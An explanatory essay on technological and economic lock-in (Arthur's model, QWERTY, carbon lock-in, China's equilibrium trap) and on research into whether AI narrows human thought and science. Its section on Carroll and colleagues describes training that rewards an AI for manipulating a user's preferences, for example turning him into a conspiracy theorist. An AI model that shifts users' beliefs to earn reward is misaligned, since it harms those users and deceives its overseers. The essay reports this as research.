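Three of these systems are well known because something went wrong with them. Suppose 1,000 heavily optimised firms and 1,000 firms with plenty of slack meet the same shock, and 30 of each collapse. A researcher who studied only the 30 optimised failures could find that every one lacked slack and blame that, although optimisation had made no difference. Efficient systems that coped attract less attention, and few people outside the car industry remember the piston rings. Benner and Tushman's study is less prone to this bias because they followed firms for two decades whether or not they got into trouble. Nissan also ran a lean system, yet it recovered about a month before Toyota, possibly because it relied less on Naka. This rough comparison suggests that hidden dependence on one factory did more harm than low stocks.

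Case studies of failures also tend to leave out the years when the system worked well. Losing 15% of the maize crop once a decade averages 1.5% a year, so Texas cytoplasm would have been worthwhile if it saved society more than that each year. It probably didn't, because the wages of the detasselling crews it replaced were a small part of the cost of growing maize. Toyota's method is more likely to have been worthwhile, because the company had decades of savings to set against the loss of 370,000 cars.

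None of the four cases shows permanent lock-in. Seed companies changed most of the crop within two years, and Toyota reorganised its supply chain while continuing to make cars. The photography firms had narrowed their search, but customers still switched to digital cameras, many of them made by electronics companies that had never made film. In each case a replacement survived outside the optimised part of the system, such as the normal maize that breeders had kept. German forestry comes closest to lock-in, because an owner who plants oak today may wait more than a century for the harvest, and most German sawmills cut softwood. Even so, many owners whose spruce has died are now planting mixed woods.

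## How often technologies and economies get stuck

The seed companies and Toyota could change course largely on their own. Changing is harder for buyers who depend on what other people use, like the bottlers whose crates and filling machines all fit the old jar. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often such dependence leaves a whole market with an inferior technology.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

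The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two new technologies, A and B, each improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. This can happen because makers learn from experience, or because users gain from being compatible with one another. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

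Suppose that, before anyone has adopted either technology, a buyer who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8. A buyer who prefers B has the opposite values. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The buyer who prefers A will nevertheless choose B if

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A)

which happens when B leads by more than 20 adopters. Once B's lead reaches 21, every new buyer chooses B, so the lead keeps growing and A never sells again. If A gets 21 ahead first, it takes the market in the same way.

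Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyses the contest with the mathematics of that gambling problem. In this example, A's chance of winning is

(A's current lead + 21) / 42

A's chance of winning the market is 50% at the start and 67% if it gets 7 buyers ahead. Changing one early buyer's choice from B to A raises that chance by nearly 5 percentage points, but changing a choice after lock-in makes no difference. Lock-in takes about 440 buyers on average, so in a market of millions, chance would usually settle the outcome before most people had bought anything.

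Chance has this power only because returns increase. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, also covers technologies that gain nothing from extra users and those that get worse as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good sites for dams. In both cases early luck averages out, and each of the two technologies ends up with about half the market.

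The better technology doesn't always win. Suppose A's supporters still prefer it by 2 points, but B's supporters prefer B by only 1. A now needs a lead of 11 buyers to win over B's supporters, while B still needs a lead of 21 to win over A's. Buyers as a group would gain more from A, yet B wins about a third of the time.

A market can also settle on the worse technology when all buyers have the same tastes. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so nobody ever tries B. If 100 people buy A, they get a total value of 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had all bought B.

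Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied that somebody could profit by preventing this mistake. A company that owned B and knew how much it would improve could sell to early buyers at a loss and charge later ones more. In this example, the company would need to give the first 20 buyers discounts totalling only 63, after which B could compete unaided. This is a good reply for a patented product with a rich owner, but it is weaker when nobody owns the technology or knows how good it will become. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, points out that the cases economists cite typically involve this kind of poor foresight.

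### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known case is the ordinary typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, an American printer whose early typewriter often jammed. Each key swung a metal arm up to the paper, and the arms clashed if the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873.

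The United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rivals were selling typewriters without typebars, some with a more sensible layout. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and people learned it on QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so students kept learning QWERTY. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

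In the 1930s August Dvorak introduced a keyboard layout that puts the most common letters under the typist's resting fingers. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that result were typical, almost every employer of typists could have saved money by retraining them to use Dvorak's layout.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, attacked this evidence. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page sympathetic to the layout, concedes that the Navy experiments were biased at best and may have been fabricated. Dvorak apparently helped oversee them, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Earle Strong ran a better-controlled government test in the 1950s that did not support retraining, though Dvorak's supporters question whether Strong was impartial. Puffert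 reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

A gain of that size may not justify switching. Suppose a typist loses the equivalent of 100 hours' work while retraining. With a 5% gain in speed, she needs 2,000 hours of typing to make up the loss. A full-time typist would take about a year, and her employer would lose money if she left sooner. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about eight years. The faster layout makes more sense for a child who has not yet learned any layout, but that child will keep encountering QWERTY keyboards.

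QWERTY was also a better design than popular accounts suggest. These accounts, including a newspaper's that Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes, claim that it was meant to slow typists down. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay tested how well it prevented jams. Using the typebar arrangement of an 1896 Remington, he counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars came together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. With QWERTY this happened about once every 860 words. On the same machine, it would have happened once every 14 words with an alphabetical keyboard and once every 27 with Dvorak's layout.

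Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit and not by accident. His counts are convincing about the layout's origin, but they don't explain why it outlived typebars. According to the Library of Congress (2023), QWERTY survived the arrival of computers and then smartphones, which have no moving keys to jam. Computer users can now change layouts with a software setting, but few do. The simplest reading is that people still use a solution to a problem that disappeared long ago, and that most of them lose very little by doing so.

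### Harmless, unlucky and avoidable lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis think the argument about QWERTY mixed up different claims, so they divided path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left one morning and keeps doing so for life. In the second, people choose sensibly with what they know, then discover that another choice would have been better and that switching now would cost too much. In the third, the loss is avoidable, because somebody knows or could find out that a feasible alternative would leave people better off even after the cost of switching, yet people don't take it.

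On this view, only avoidable losses count as market failures, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has demonstrated one. They examined the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and VHS, which people often cite as a victory for the worse product. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a bigger cassette that held more tape, and when the electronics company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, VHS overtook Betamax within months. Despite Betamax's early lead, customers seem to have got the longer recording time they wanted. But Puffert cites research showing that manufacturers and shops also backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to win.

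The classification helps a government decide whether to intervene, since there is no point in ordering a change that costs more than it gains. It is less useful for judging how badly a society can get stuck. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call a choice inefficient if nobody could have foreseen its harm and it is now too expensive to reverse, even though the country may lose a great deal from it.

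### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more expensive example of lock-in than keyboards. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because of the Cold War. Engineers had developed it for American submarines, which needed compact reactors. According to Puffert's summary, the United States then rushed it into civilian use because demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear energy mattered more politically than finding the most efficient design. Each new reactor gave engineers more experience with light water, so the design remained the rational choice for the next one.

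Cowan believed there were sound engineering reasons to think other designs might have been better than light water with the same amount of development. Nobody can check this, because no other design received as much. Britain comes closest to a test. It built gas-cooled reactors for decades, then chose a light-water design for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. That choice could mean light water was better all along, or that other countries had spent 40 years improving it. The lock-in was never complete, since Canada still runs heavy-water reactors.

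### Carbon lock-in

Cowan's case involves one type of machine. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, applied the idea to whole energy systems. He argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together and reinforced one another. For example, drivers buy petrol cars because filling stations are everywhere, and companies build filling stations because people drive petrol cars. Governments then build roads and collect fuel taxes, mechanics learn to repair petrol engines, and families move to suburbs reachable only by car. A better engine has to displace all of this, and the people who depend on the old arrangement can vote and lobby against the change.

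Solar and wind power have weakened carbon lock-in considerably since Unruh wrote, partly because of increasing returns. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% for each doubling of the total number made. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89%. Governments paid for much of the early growth. Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded production enormously. This fits Arthur's 1983 warning that a small subsidy will not revive a technology that has fallen behind, while a large one can shift the whole market to it. Without the subsidies, panels would probably have improved much more slowly.

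Wind and solar supplied less than 2% of the world's electricity in 2010 and about 15% in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember. Britain got about two fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024.

Existing power plants are harder to displace than planned ones. Suppose a new solar farm can sell electricity for £45 a megawatt-hour and a new coal plant needs £70. A company that wants more capacity will build solar. But an existing coal plant may need only £35 for fuel and upkeep, because its owner has already paid to build it, so it keeps running until solar gets cheaper or a tax makes coal more expensive. Solar also needs storage or another source of power at night.

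Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use directly. Fossil fuels still provide roughly four fifths of the world's total energy, and most ships, aircraft, steelworks and cement kilns depend on them. Carbon lock-in has therefore weakened a great deal for new power stations but much less for the economy as a whole.

### China's high-level equilibrium trap

An economy might also get stuck because it works well. China had printing, gunpowder and a large iron industry centuries before Europe's industrial revolution, and a Chinese treatise of 1313 describes a water-powered machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles. The machine later went out of use. The historian Mark Elvin attributed such cases to a "high-level equilibrium trap" in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973).

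Elvin argued that by the late eighteenth century Chinese farmers were getting nearly as much from their land as anyone could without modern science. Each improvement had fed more people, so the population grew until little surplus remained. Labour became cheap, while land, timber and metal became expensive, so it made sense for owners to save materials and hire more workers. Merchants with good markets and cheap water transport could usually relieve a local shortage by bringing in goods, which removed another reason to invent.

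Suppose a machine costs 100 a year to own and run, and replaces three workers. If each worker earns 50 a year, the machine saves 150 in wages and the owner should buy it. If each earns 20, it saves only 60 and the owner shouldn't. That decision is correct, but it means nobody gains the experience that would lead to a better machine. The organisations March described fell into a similar pattern when they refined familiar methods because new ones gave poor results at first.

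In 1995 the economist Justin Yifu Lin raised a serious objection to the idea that crowding prevented mechanisation in China. Wars and epidemics had sharply reduced the population more than once, leaving more land for each survivor, but mechanisation did not resume in those periods. Another difficulty is that owners want to cut any large cost, and a cotton merchant with thousands of badly paid spinners still has a large wage bill.

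Kenneth Pomeranz offered a rival account in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He compared England with the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, and argued that their living standards, markets and shortages of land were broadly similar until about 1800. On this view, China was in no special trap, and England would have run into the same limits without two pieces of luck. The first was coal close to its industrial centres. China's main deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta, and fires were a bigger problem in those mines than flooding, so miners had less use for the steam pumps that British engineers gradually turned into general-purpose engines. The second was access to land in the Americas, worked largely by enslaved people. Pomeranz estimated that replacing American cotton with English wool in 1830 would have taken more than 20 million acres of pasture.

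Later research suggests that China fell behind Europe earlier than Pomeranz argued. Robert Allen and colleagues found in 2011 that unskilled workers in eighteenth-century Beijing, Suzhou and Canton earned far less than those in London or Amsterdam, and lived about as well as workers in the poorer parts of Europe. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated in 2018 that by the mid-eighteenth century the gap between China and the leading European economies was too large for regional differences within China to explain. The records are patchy, and historians still dispute both the Chinese and the English wage figures, but these findings make it unlikely that the delta was level with England in 1800.

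This evidence supports Elvin's claim that Chinese labour was cheap. It doesn't show that cheap labour was what held back invention, or that the economy could not have escaped without outside help. Many historians still accept Pomeranz's claim that coal and American land mattered, but they give more weight than he did to wages, science and the state. Few would now attribute the whole difference to a trap.

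Later events also limit the idea. Labour in Shanghai was still cheap in the 1890s, but Chinese and foreign firms opened mechanised cotton mills there because others had by then spent a century improving the machines. Low wages may therefore discourage early, clumsy versions of a machine without discouraging people from buying later, improved ones. A stagnant economy can start growing again by copying technology, provided that people elsewhere have kept inventing.

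### How long lock-in lasts and what ends it

The best evidence of a large loss comes from British railways. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked their "silly little bobtailed" coal wagons, which were far smaller than American or German ones. Puffert describes later research by Peter Scott, who found that bigger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society about 24% a year on the investment. But mines and other private owners owned many of the wagons, regulations entitled these owners to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the fleet had changed. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found that few customers benefited.

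Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has lasted longer and probably cost less. George Stephenson used the width he knew from a mining tramway near Newcastle, and more than half the world's railways still use it. Many engineers would choose a wider gauge today but don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting. Differences between gauges have been more expensive. North America had six gauges in common use by the 1870s and standardised quickly once long-distance traffic grew, because the companies cooperated. Spain kept its own gauge, and one estimate put the cost of converting it at $5 billion.

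Natural changes sometimes end a lock-in that people can't. A farmer who relies on insects to eat pests can lose those insects to pesticides drifting from the next field, so neighbours tend to use the same method. Puffert notes that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes forced a whole district to change methods.

Most of the cases that ended did so within decades, once someone changed the rules, paid for a large switch or brought in a better technology from outside. The longest-lasting cases, such as QWERTY and Stephenson's gauge, have survived partly because they do too little harm to be worth replacing. Even these are less than two centuries old in their modern form, a tiny fraction of the time AI might hold an institution's values in place. Large losses can last a generation or more when the people who would pay for a change are not the ones who would benefit, as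 with the coal wagons.

Nobody knows how common costly lock-in is. According to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Arthur's article has more than 13,000 citations, but the same few examples keep reappearing. David called the question open in 1985, and Puffert still thought in 2008 that economists could not assess the overall importance of path dependence. The bias towards well-known failures probably makes lock-in seem more common than it is. But most losing technologies disappear before anyone finds out how good they could have become. Arthur mentions a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam car could weigh about as much as a petrol car and use fuel that was no more expensive. Petrol cars had won 70 years earlier, and nobody has since spent enough on steam cars to find out whether the study was right.

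## Whether AI narrows what people think and study

Steam cars may have lost to petrol cars partly because people stopped working on them, and good ideas can disappear in the same way. Some researchers fear that AI will make this more common. Hundreds of millions of people now take advice from a handful of AI systems trained on much the same text. If these systems favour familiar ideas, people may stop looking for others.

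The fear that AI narrows what people think and study combines three claims, about individual novelty, collective diversity and lock-in, and each needs different evidence. Suppose ten restaurants ask the same chatbot for a new dish, and all ten start serving miso aubergine. Individual novelty has risen because each menu has something new on it, but collective diversity has fallen because the menus are more alike. The dish isn't locked in, since any cook could drop it next week. It would be locked in if something kept it on every menu even after customers had tired of it.

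### How a shared adviser could preserve a mistake

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument for lock-in. They worry about false beliefs that a whole population holds confidently and that opposing evidence can hardly change. In their account, a language model learns what people believe from their writing and repeats it to them. People mistake this for independent confirmation, become more confident and write more of the same, which developers use to train the next model. As the cycle repeats, everyone counts the same evidence many times over.

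For example, a villager who thinks the local bridge is 90 metres long might post that figure online. If an AI system later gives her the same figure, she will probably feel surer of it, although nobody has measured the bridge again.

The formal model has N members (one AI system and N − 1 people), who all try to estimate the same fixed number. In each round, every member makes one measurement with random error. A member's private belief is the average of their own measurements, while their aggregate belief also includes information from other members. The AI exchanges information with every person, but people don't exchange information with each other. Members cannot see each other's private beliefs.

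The model measures confidence by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a belief. Each new measurement adds the same amount to a member's private precision, p. To find their aggregate precision, people add the AI's precision multiplied by a trust weight, λ₂. The AI adds each person's precision multiplied by another weight, λ₁. A weight of 1 counts the other member's belief in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it. If h is each person's aggregate precision and a is the AI's, then

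aₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + (N − 1)λ₁hₜ

hₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + λ₂aₜ

Putting the first equation into the second gives

hₜ₊₂ = pₜ₊₂ + λ₂pₜ₊₁ + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂hₜ

The last term is people's earlier confidence, which returns to them through the AI two rounds later. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, less confidence returns than went in, and confidence grows in proportion to the evidence. If the product is above 1, more returns than went in, so confidence grows exponentially while the evidence grows by only a fixed amount per round.

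With 101 members and trust weights of 0.09, the factor is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81. People end up about 5.7 times as confident as their own measurements would justify, which is reasonable because the group has 101 times as many measurements as one person. New measurements keep correcting the estimate, and it converges on the truth.

With weights of 0.11, the factor is 1.21. Over 200 rounds, each person's own evidence grows 200-fold, but the loop multiplies the earliest confidence by about 190 million. The earliest measurements are amplified most because they have been through the loop the most times, much as an early lead grows when a technology has increasing returns. In the long run, the first ten rounds carry about 61% of the weight in everyone's belief and the first fifty carry 99%, so later measurements hardly change that belief even though they are just as accurate.

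The theorem stating this result uses μ̂, the symbol for the private belief, for the belief that will not converge on the truth when the factor is above 1, but it makes sense only if it is about ν̂, the aggregate belief. The private belief is the average of a person's own independent measurements, so it always converges on the truth, whatever the AI tells them. The proof in Appendix B follows the error in ν̂. So people in the model keep collecting evidence that points to the right answer, but give it almost no weight.

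In the model, a belief is "false" unless it is exactly true, so a false belief may be very close to the truth. With 101 members and weights of 0.11, the final error would typically be about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because even the first ten rounds contain about a thousand measurements. Stronger trust would make the error larger, because the final belief would depend on fewer rounds. The loop would do more harm if everyone started with the same mistake and later evidence would normally have corrected it.

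Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI did the same, the threshold would be harder to pass in a large population than it looks. For example, if the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the factor would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The risk of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether developers' training methods treat a million users who agree as a million independent sources of evidence.

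The lock-in also lasts only as long as the trust does. If the weights fell from 0.11 to 0.09 after 200 rounds, the excess confidence would shrink by a tenth per round, and new evidence would outweigh it about 150 rounds later. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that changes slowly, but only if the factor stays above 1. People might not lower their trust in time, since they would be almost certain that the AI was right. They could also learn the truth from fact-checkers, or from AI systems that had learned something without copying people.

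### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to play 100 agents with opinions about a topic from a Reddit debate forum. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" and then restated their views. The authority was the same model, and it got its opinions from the agents.

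Another model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents discussing Ginsburg began in two opposing camps, with an average score near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them scored about 0.9. Discussions of the other three topics also ended near one extreme or the other.

The instructions may explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert and required each agent to take an unambiguous position in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex. The agents also received no new evidence from outside the group. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence that real users would move to extremes, since many of them could say they weren't sure.

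### Evidence from real conversations

WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT through another website, provides a test with real users. It contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, then extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and grouped them into a tree of ever broader clusters. They were most interested in the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

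Their main measure, lineage diversity, is equivalent to

D = 1 − log E[T / T(u,v)] / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree, and T(u,v) is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. E is the average over many such pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 1 if the smallest cluster containing a typical pair is the whole tree, and 0.5 if that cluster has 1,000 concepts. D is 0 if every concept chosen is the same. Unlike a count of different words, D reflects the fact that "prayer" and "worship" are closer to each other than either is to "tax".

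If chatbots narrow people's thinking, the concepts people use with them should become less diverse over time. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Some users may have moved particular kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues don't think this fully explains the difference. When they included every kind of concept, diversity fell among users of both models.

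In a second test, Qiu and colleagues examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The new version might speed up the loss of diversity if it had learned from more recent human writing. Their regression kink design fits one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, and checks whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses chatbots, should not cause an abrupt change on that date. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches.

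The test doesn't show what caused the bend. A new version may refuse different questions or be better at different tasks, and either could change what people ask about. Its release might also coincide with some other event. The test also doesn't directly show that the new versions had learned from the earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops happened and describe the evidence as preliminary.

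The researchers also followed individual heavy users, controlling for language, conversation length and other factors. Each version switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six measures draw on overlapping sets of conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between six separate studies would be.

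These results cover models from 2023 and early 2024, which are now several generations old. They also describe what people typed, and someone may ask a narrower range of questions without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot's answers. Such experiments would test the hypothesis much more directly if they also measured people's beliefs and whether good contrary evidence changed their minds.

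### When training rewards influence

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the AI has no incentive to keep people's beliefs fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how training could create one. Developers often train AI to satisfy people's preferences as though those preferences never changed. If the AI can alter them, it may score higher by making people easier to please.

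In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he did. The first one he sees gives the AI a score of −100, but it changes his preferences, so each later one scores 100. By the third, the AI's total score is positive. Training that rewards the AI for Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would remove this problem but create another. If he already liked conspiracy theories when training began, the AI would keep showing them to him, when he might otherwise have outgrown them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of defining the AI's goal and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

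These are mathematical examples, so they don't show how often real products influence people in this way. Such influence also wouldn't necessarily make society more uniform, because an AI could push different users in different directions.

### Generic pictures and average choices

AI can also reduce variety even when it isn't being used to influence anyone. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one program draw a picture from a prompt, a second program describe the picture, and the first draw a new picture from that description. They repeated this for 100 rounds in each of 700 runs, with varied prompts and seven randomness settings. Every run converged on what they call "visual elevator music", with only 12 main motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

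Small losses that accumulate can explain such a large change. Suppose each new picture keeps 95% of the unusual details in the one before, and the programs replace the rest with whatever is most common in their training pictures. About 90% of the original unusual details would remain after two rounds, but only 0.6% after 100. Someone who asks for a single illustration and edits it by hand would lose very little, but a company that let programs rework one another's output without supervision could lose nearly everything distinctive.

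Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that the researchers found the same pattern with four image generators and four describers, and with longer prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one pair of programs. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100, but some suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Escaping the narrow range of motifs seems harder than escaping any one motif, at least while no person introduces something new.

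Choices can narrow for a similar reason. CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* reports that Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School and her co-authors compared more than 110,000 real decisions by 1,000 people with the choices of AI agents. The agents favoured more common options and explored a narrower range. Even the agents that had information about the person they were choosing for kept to the safer part of that person's tastes.

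Suppose someone eats Italian food on 60% of evenings out, Thai on 25% and something else on 15%. An assistant that always predicts the most likely choice will recommend Italian every time. No other fixed recommendation would be right more often, but someone who always follows it will stop eating anything else on evenings out. A town can lose its Thai restaurants this way, even though many people there like Thai food.

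The comparison shows what AI would choose, but people don't have to accept its advice. They may ignore a dull suggestion, or use an assistant to buy shoes but choose their own holidays. Matz suggests an "exploration mode" for people who want less conventional recommendations. If that worked, the narrowing would result from companies' design choices and would be fairly easy to reverse.

### The breadth of science

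Narrowing would matter more in science than in everyday choices such as what to have for dinner, because scientists are supposed to look for what others have missed. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It used a language model to find papers that used AI among 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

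AI seems to help individual scientists' careers. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Successful scientists may be more likely to take up AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people whose early careers had been similar.

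To measure breadth, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was also shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

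Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". Researchers in a new field usually respond to one another's work, but here many build separately on one famous result, and some may repeat each other's work without knowing it. However, an AI paper and the papers citing it together covered 3.46% more ground than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it.

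One study suggests that scientists use AI mainly where data are already plentiful. It found almost no link between AI use and a topic's funding or earlier impact, but a clear link with the amount of data available. A biologist can train a program on thousands of known protein structures, but someone studying the origin of life has very little data to use. If the first biologist publishes more and is promoted sooner, young scientists have a good reason to work on similar topics. The organisations March described favoured familiar methods because the rewards came sooner, and AI may strengthen the same preference across science.

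The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not compare science today with science before AI, though Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by this amount. When fewer than 1 paper in 100 uses AI, science as a whole can keep getting broader even if the AI papers are narrower. The comparison also uses equal-sized batches, so it leaves out the extra papers that AI helps people write. In addition, a language model may rate papers that share a method as similar partly because their abstracts share technical words.

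Most of the data also predate chatbots. Results from the newest period are consistent with the earlier ones, but the authors treat them as preliminary and acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Research that used AI tended to combine existing knowledge in newer ways, study more novel subjects, and receive more citations in both the short and the long term. The results depended on how researchers used AI. Work that adapted it creatively to the researchers' own field had high impact and novel subjects.

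Both studies could be right, because one measures how new each paper is and the other measures how widely papers are spread across topics. If a hundred laboratories move to the same newly discovered group of proteins, every paper may be novel while the field covers fewer questions. A better test of whether AI narrows whole fields would track similar fields over time and check whether researchers in those that adopted AI sooner dropped questions that researchers in the others kept studying.

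Even if the contraction is real, it would not amount to lock-in, because scientists could return to the neglected questions if funders paid for the work and enough people still knew how to do it. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, wants AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. *The Thrill of Surprise*, his project page at the University of Chicago, warns that without deliberate intervention, scientists will probably keep optimising what they already know.

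### Whether AI deepens existing paradigms

Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that science already relies on the same basic ideas across the many topics it covers. He compares science to gradient descent, a method of training AI that improves a system through many small steps. The method can get stuck, like a walker in fog who always goes downhill and stops in the first hollow, even if there is a much deeper valley over the next ridge. Mabrok thinks scientists similarly keep making small improvements to theories they would do better to replace.

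He gives each possible framework f a cost, C(f). The cost is higher if the framework leaves more unexplained, makes calculation harder or obscures how nature works. His thesis is that, for the present framework,

∇C(f_now) ≈ 0, but C(f_now) > C(f*)

The first part means that no small change would help much, and the second means that some very different framework, f*, would be better. Scientists stay with their current framework because students spend years learning the standard mathematics, reviewers judge papers by methods they know, and funders prefer projects that already have promising results.

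Mabrok discusses AI both as a way to explore other frameworks and as a possible "lock-in amplifier". AI could increase lock-in because a system trained on published papers learns from far more examples of standard methods than of unusual ones. If a physicist gets excellent help with standard methods and poor help with unusual ones, she has a new reason to use the same methods as everyone else, and her papers then become training data for the next system.

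It is hard to test whether science is stuck in this way, because nobody knows what f* is or how much better it would be. One of Mabrok's own cases also suggests that useful ideas can cross institutional barriers. In 1894, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift, but mathematicians at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider. German researchers took up a similar approach. Mabrok argues that the theory became standard because wartime aeronautics gave it momentum. But Britain was on the winning side of the First World War and still adopted the German theory, largely because it worked.

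Another of his examples is turbulence, which physicists still can't fully explain with the standard Navier–Stokes equations. He suggests the equations may be part of the problem, and points to methods that simulate a fluid as many separate particles on a grid. These methods are already widely used, so the standard approach hasn't excluded them. They also give nearly the same answers as the standard equations in ordinary conditions, so they are useful but don't show that physicists missed a better theory.

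### New moves in Go and proofs in mathematics

There is some evidence from professional Go, a board game, that AI can lead people to explore a wider range of options. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players, and strong programs soon became widely available. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After the programs appeared, players made better moves, and more of their moves had never been tried before.

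The feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe was much weaker in Go. Go programs improved largely by playing against themselves, so they could offer players new evidence instead of repeating what the players already believed. Players could also test the advice more clearly than people can usually test political opinions or film recommendations, because a bad idea in Go tends to lose games.

The study provides less evidence about collective diversity, because players can keep finding new moves in the middle of a game while their openings become more alike. Many professionals copied the programs' most common openings, including an early invasion of the corner that teachers had long discouraged. But this copying ended a habit that had lasted for generations, which is evidence against the idea that AI must preserve old beliefs.

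Mathematics may be a more important case. AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches its description.

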